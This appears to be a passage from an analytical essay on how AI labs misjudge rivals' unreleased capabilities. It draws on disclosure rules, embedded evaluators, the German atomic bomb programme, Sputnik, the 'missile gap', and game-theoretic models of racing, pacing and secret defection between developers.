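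This reasoning has several weak points. Developers may train their models on tasks like those in public benchmarks, which makes followers look closer than they are. An average of the gaps that have closed also leaves out those still open, which may turn out to be the longest. Most importantly, followers learn from the models leaders release, either by distilling them or by seeing that some ability is possible. They can't distil a model that stays in-house, so they may take much longer to match it than a released one.

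The time between a leader's release and a follower's matching release also understates how far behind the follower is. If a leader keeps a model in-house for six months before releasing it, and a follower matches it four months after the release, the follower reached that level ten months after the leader did.

A follower's release shows that it has the ability by that date, but not when it gained it. Suppose one of the four silent rivals releases a comparable model in October. In April, when the lab was deciding whether to sell its own, the rival might have been testing a finished model or just starting to train one. If the October model can describe events from July without looking them up, the rival can't have finished that version in April, although it may have had an earlier version that was nearly as good. Evidence from October also comes too late for the lab's decision in April.

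### Duties to disclose and promises of access

Governments can get information sooner than competitors can. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires summaries of internal risk, normally every quarter. These go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the public records law. Officials may therefore learn about a withheld model that the public and rival labs have not heard of, though the summaries need not describe how capable the model is.

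SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A lagging lab that claimed to be withholding a dangerous model it didn't have might break this rule. To prove a violation, the state would have to find out which models the lab had.

The European Union's code of practice is little help in explaining why a lab has not released a model, because a lab that never puts a model on the market may never have to report on it. A company that follows the code sends the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of its riskiest models by the time it puts the model on the market. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it when it appeared in July 2025. Companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose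 models began in August 2025. The Act set August 2026 as the start of the Commission's powers to enforce those duties.

The AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has used, or will use, more than 10²⁵ operations in training. All frontier systems are probably well above that threshold. It is less clear whether the duty covers a model that stays in-house, and a notification would show only that the developer had trained a large model.

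The promise that could reveal the most is to embed outside evaluators in the leading labs, but no law enforces it. In September 2026 Amodei called for such evaluators, committed Anthropic to accepting them, and named METR as a suitable choice. Altman supported giving independent evaluators access like that of employees. ETV Bharat quotes McCandlish as saying that the work behind METR's November report began well before the promise and was separate from it. He still described the embedded evaluators as part of a commitment, though either company could change its mind.

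An evaluator embedded in a lab could learn about a new model at about the same time as the staff, so the lab would find it hard to pass off its second-best model as its best. How much the public would learn depends on what the evaluator may publish. In METR's second exercise, Anthropic could remove anything it liked. According to thezvi, METR could respond only by stating what access it had been given, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether the findings depended on the missing material.

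The lab with four silent rivals would need such evaluators to confirm only whether each rival had a comparable model and whether that model was ready to release. But a company withholding a model for commercial reasons would want to keep that secret, and a company that is behind would be no keener to have that fact published. If only Anthropic and OpenAI had evaluators, the lab would also still have to guess about any rival that had made no such promise.

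## What happens when rivals misjudge each other's ability

Labs that have to guess at each other's ability will sometimes guess wrong. AI is too young to offer many cases where the facts later came out, but the race for the atomic bomb is an older example. The United States started building the bomb largely because it feared Germany would have one first, and Germany turned out to be far behind.

### The German atomic programme

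The fear was reasonable at first. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. The German army began a research programme that September, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, soon became its leading theorist.

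By 1942 the two countries' efforts had diverged. The German army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and gave up control of the research. When Heisenberg briefed the armaments minister, Albert Speer, that June, the physicists asked for so little money that Speer recalled it in his memoirs. The United States committed to an industrial project that came to employ more than 100,000 people, and in December its physicists achieved a chain reaction, which German physicists never did.

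The Americans didn't know this, and their ignorance affected how much risk they took. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes how the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. The calculations made this look improbable, but Teller and his colleagues worried about it until after the first test. Emery-Xu and his co-authors think that uncertainty about German progress was part of why development took priority over safety. Einstein told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

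The Alsos mission, a team of American soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies through Europe, discovered the mistake. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read papers that the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had left behind. They showed that Germany had no bomb and no prospect of one soon. Joseph Rotblat, who had assumed in 1939 that scientists elsewhere were doing experiments like his, left the Manhattan Project within weeks because its original purpose was gone. Almost everyone else stayed, and the discovery did little to slow the project, which already had its factories and staff, while the United States was still at war with Japan.

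After the war some of the Germans suggested that they had held back. The British had interned ten German scientists, including Heisenberg and Weizsäcker, at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recorded their conversations. On the evening of 6 August 1945 they heard about Hiroshima. Heisenberg at first refused to believe it. Weizsäcker then suggested that they had failed because the physicists, on principle, had not wanted to succeed. Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of fission, answered: "I don't believe that but I am thankful we didn't succeed." Heisenberg admitted that in spring 1942 they would not have had the moral courage to ask the government for 120,000 men.

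In his published account, Heisenberg wrote only that circumstances had spared the German physicists the decision whether to build a bomb. Robert Jungk's popular history *Brighter than a Thousand Suns* (1956) presented them as men who had followed their consciences. The British government released the Farm Hall transcripts in 1992, but they did not settle whether the physicists had been unable or unwilling to build a bomb. On the evening they heard about Hiroshima, Heisenberg estimated that a bomb would need about a ton of uranium-235, although the Hiroshima bomb contained only 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. Paul Lawrence Rose took this as proof that Heisenberg had never understood how a bomb would work. Thomas Powers argued that he had understood it and kept it from the authorities. A German army report of February 1942 had given a range of 10 to 100 kilograms, so somebody in the programme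 had a much better figure. Mark Walker, whose account relies most on the programme's own records, found neither resistance nor a determined attempt to build a bomb.

Historians also dispute what Heisenberg wanted when he visited the Danish physicist Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen in September 1941. Heisenberg later said he had hoped that physicists on both sides might agree not to build atomic weapons. In letters he never sent, which his family released in 2002, Bohr recalled being told that Germany was working on them. If Heisenberg's account is true, Bohr mistook an offer of restraint for a sign that Germany was racing to build a bomb.

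In 1945 Germany was clearly unable to build a bomb. In 1942 its inability was closer to a choice, since the army turned down an industrial effort, though Germany would probably have failed even if it had tried. The army refused because it thought a bomb would take too long, not out of restraint. Some of the physicists were also reluctant, and Hahn's relief sounds sincere, but their reluctance didn't decide the outcome. Weizsäcker gave his explanation only after they knew they had lost.

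### How a lag in visibility undermines pacing

For years the Americans had no reliable view of German progress. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, analyzes how a delay in seeing a rival's progress affects competitors who would both prefer to go slowly. In their model, two firms can each develop AI at any speed from zero, a pause, to one, a race. Safety, meaning the state of alignment research and society's preparations, improves at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than one.

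A disaster cannot happen while the more capable firm stays within what safety can handle. Beyond that point, one can happen at any time and end both firms' profits, and the risk stays the same or rises as capability gets further ahead of safety. Before a disaster, a firm's profits grow at rate α when its own capability advances at full speed and shrink at rate β when its rival's does.

The firms are pacing if both advance exactly as fast as safety does. When the risk is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), each firm does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Between that level and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so neither firm can gain by changing its behaviour alone. Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing at all times is not.

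Suppose α is 20% a year, β is 10%, safety improves at half of full speed, and firms discount future profits by 30% a year. One of the paper's illustrations uses the same proportions. The two cutoffs are then 5% and 10% risk a year. If developing beyond the safe level carries a constant risk of 7.5% a year, pacing forever is worth 4 years of current profit to each firm, and racing forever is worth 3.6. Both prefer to pace, and if each can see at once when the other speeds up, neither has a reason to break the arrangement.

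Now suppose that a firm's internal models become visible only when it deploys them, after a lag *L*, and that one firm secretly goes to full speed. During the lag, its public models look exactly as they would if it were still pacing, so its rival keeps pacing. When the first of the faster models appears, the rival starts racing too. Because both firms are now at full speed, the rival can't catch up, and the firm that cheated keeps a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) until a disaster occurs.

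When the risk is constant at λ, the value of cheating simplifies to:

*B*(*L*) = 1/*u* − (1/*u* − 1/*v*)*e*^(−*uL*)

Here *r* is the discount rate, *u* is *r* − α + β*g* + λ, and *v* is *r* − α + β + λ. With no lag, cheating is worth 1/*v*, the same as an open race. As the lag grows, the value of cheating rises towards 1/*u*, the value of racing against a rival that never responds. Between the two cutoffs, pacing can last only if *B*(*L*) is no greater than the value of pacing, 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)).

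| Lag before internal models become visible | Lead from cheating, in years of full-speed work | Value of cheating, in years of current profit | Can pacing last? (It is worth 4.00) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.64 | Yes |
| 1 year | 0.5 | 3.80 | Yes |
| 2 years | 1 | 3.93 | Yes |
| 3 years | 1.5 | 4.03 | No |

In this example, pacing can last with a lag of up to about 2.7 years, but this limit is very sensitive to the risk. It falls to under 11 months if the risk is 6% a year and rises to about six years if the risk is 9%. At 10% or more, pacing can last with any lag, because racing is too dangerous to be worthwhile even if it goes undetected. Nobody knows the right values for real labs, so the direction of the effect is more useful than the exact figures.

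Shortening the lag makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it, because two firms that each expect the other to race will still race, whatever the lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through embedded evaluators. They assume that a hidden AI system is harmless until its maker deploys it, so their analysis leaves out accidents that internal use could cause.

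Faster news can make matters worse when firms distrust each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that a firm that stops can never restart, and that its rival learns of the stop after a random delay. Each firm also suspects that the other may be the kind that never stops. In one example, a firm sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop, and racing leads to disaster after one unit of time on average.

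If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units on average to arrive, the firms can still both stop at once, each trusting the other to do the same. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, because news arrives fast enough that each firm is tempted to carry on until it sees the other stop. If it takes less than about 0.6 units, stopping first is worthwhile, because a willing rival will soon notice and follow.

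### When knowledge makes a race more dangerous

An older model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), supports a more general warning about openness. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum *µ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety, wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster. A team's enmity *e* measures how much it minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

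If every team's capability is public, the leader can afford a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.6 allows safety of 0.6 and leaves a 40% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.1 leaves a 90% chance, because a leader who took more care would lose to the team just behind. If teams know only their own capability, strong teams take more care and weak ones gamble, so the danger comes from races in which every team is weak. The following figures, worked out from the paper's formulas, give the chance of disaster with two teams:

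| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in both rows. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues could argue that ignorance was also realistic, because researchers knew their resources but had little idea how hard AI would be. Labs now test their own models constantly, so the practical choice is between the last two columns, and which is safer depends on the circumstances. Public knowledge is more dangerous in the first row and less dangerous in the second, where cutting corners matters more relative to skill and the teams care less about losing.

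Emery-Xu and colleagues generalised this model by adding luck. In their version, a team with a lead of *d*, after subtracting each side's safety, wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*md*)), where *e* is now the mathematical constant and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. If *m* is 0, each team has an even chance, and if it is very large, the slightest lead wins, as in the original model.

They found that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. Openness makes competitors compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut corners if they learn that they are close. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners improves the chance of winning only slightly, so close competitors have less reason to do it. In the example they plot, the two effects of openness balance when *m* is 6. At that value, a lead of 0.1 gives a team a 65% chance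 of winning.

### Why the answers differ

Much of the disagreement between the two models comes from what competitors learn. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms know they start level and later learn whether the other has sped up. Armstrong and colleagues instead model teams that learn how strong each competitor is, and that strength is fixed. A firm with evidence that its rival is cheating can respond, and the expected response discourages cheating. But a team that learns its rival is strong can respond only by taking less care.

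It also matters whether rivals compete once or over time. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their level of safety once, and one of them wins everything that matters, so there is no later stage in which to reward restraint or punish its absence. Fudenberg and Koh's firms earn profits for as long as they avoid disaster, so each has future profits that its rival can threaten. Labs that expect to sell competing products for decades are more like these firms. If they believe that the first to automate AI research will leave the others behind for good, they are more like the teams in *Racing to the Precipice*, and news that a rival is close behind becomes more dangerous.

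In practice, a disclosure usually reveals both how capable a lab is and how it has behaved. A report that a lab's internal model finished training in July may show both that the lab kept to an agreed pace and that it is ahead of a competitor. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that developers who see a competitor's test results before release could rush their own products out, or decide that they have to sacrifice safety to catch up. For similar reasons, *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) recommends that early signs of dangerous capabilities go to government AI safety institutes, which would keep them secure.

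That would limit the harm Armstrong and colleagues describe, but secrecy towards rivals would remove the deterrent in Fudenberg and Koh's model, unless someone told the rivals when a lab broke an agreement. An evaluator could perhaps report only whether each lab had kept to the agreed pace and leave out how good its models were. Even that report would reveal something about the lab's ability if the pace depended on reaching a certain capability.

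### Uncertainty and a moratorium

Uncertainty has also figured in arguments about whether states could agree to stop. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) consider two states that can either race to build superintelligence or pause. They assume a 15% risk of catastrophe if a state races and wins. They set the benefit of winning safely at 1, and the harm from a catastrophe, *C*, can be larger than that.

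Suppose the states are equally capable and the winner takes everything. When uncertainty is low (0.1 in the model), a state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival only if *C* is at least 1.59. If uncertainty doubles to 0.2, a *C* of 0.76 is enough. If the rival is racing, the *C* needed for a state to pause alone falls even more, from 8.9 to 2.2. Moderate uncertainty therefore widens the range of *C* in which a pause serves each state's own interests.

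Roussel and colleagues describe this as uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built, but in their equations it works as luck in deciding who wins. Someone always wins the race, and both states know exactly how far apart they are. Doubling the uncertainty from 0.1 to 0.2 is the same as halving Emery-Xu and colleagues' *m* from 10 to 5. The result therefore supports the earlier finding that less decisive races are safer, but it does not directly show what happens when states misjudge each other.

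Roussel and colleagues leave that question for later work. They expect that uncertainty about who is ahead would also make a pause easier, and cite Armstrong and his co-authors in support. Emery-Xu and colleagues' results give reason to doubt this, because they found that a race involving a good deal of luck was safer when rivals' capabilities were clearly known. States that know they are far apart may find it easier to stop than states that each fear the other is about to win.

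### Taking a restrained leader for a laggard

None of these models includes a competitor who is confidently wrong about a rival's ability, but their logic suggests how such a competitor would behave. Suppose a lab is withholding a finished system, and a rival with a slightly weaker one concludes that the lab has no comparable system. The rival believes it has a comfortable lead, so it spends longer on safety. While the mistake lasts, it probably makes the race less dangerous.

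Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of South Africa, which secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race, because its rivals did not know how far behind they were. Most of South Africa's neighbours could not have built a bomb anyway, which weakens the example.

The calm can end suddenly when a rival's true ability comes to light. Before October 1957 the United States underestimated Soviet progress on satellites, and President Eisenhower gave the speed of the American programme low priority. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik he made speed a priority, and the United States launched its first satellite within four months. A lab that learns its rival has had a better system for half a year might likewise hurry and cut its own testing short.

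Mistaking restraint for inability can also prevent cooperation. A leader may deliberately slow down in the hope that others will do the same, but a rival that thinks the leader is merely slow sees no restraint to reciprocate and continues at full speed. When the leader notices, it concludes that its restraint has achieved nothing and speeds up as well. A rival that believes no other lab could release such a system will also make less allowance for the unilateralist's curse, and so release its own on weaker evidence of safety.

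### Taking a laggard for a restrained leader

When a lab wrongly believes that a silent rival has a frontier system, its reaction depends on how long it expects the silence to last. If it thinks the rival could release at any moment, it speeds up, as the Americans did in their race against Germany and again in the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out long-range missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds by 1959. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how this expectation pushed the United States to build up its own missiles rapidly. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

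Khrushchev wanted the Americans to think they were too far behind to compete. A lagging lab that hints it has a powerful unreleased model, to impress investors or gain credit for caution, takes a similar risk. Its competitors may believe the hint and work faster, which leaves the lab even further behind.

If the lab instead wrongly believes the rival is holding back, it may slow its own work in return while the rival works as fast as it can. This does no harm in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, where the follower is supposed to race until it draws level. The leader waits for it, as long as safety isn't too far behind, and then both pace. But if the follower never meant to slow down, the leader has given up its lead for nothing and may learn this only after a delay.

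*Safety Not Guaranteed*, in which Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe model races between states, suggests that if hostility between the competitors is moderate, or if the laggard has little capability, the laggard will deploy a dangerous technology only once it has caught up with the leader. A lab that had mistaken such a laggard for a cautious leader would see no sign of its error until the laggard caught up.

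The manager's belief that all four silent rivals have the system could therefore lead the lab to opposite conclusions. If the rivals have refused to sell it, their refusal is a reason to hold back. But any of them could also release it tomorrow, which is a reason to hurry, and a sales team would probably point this out. If his colleague is right that the rivals are behind, the lab has less outside evidence about the danger but more time to test for it.
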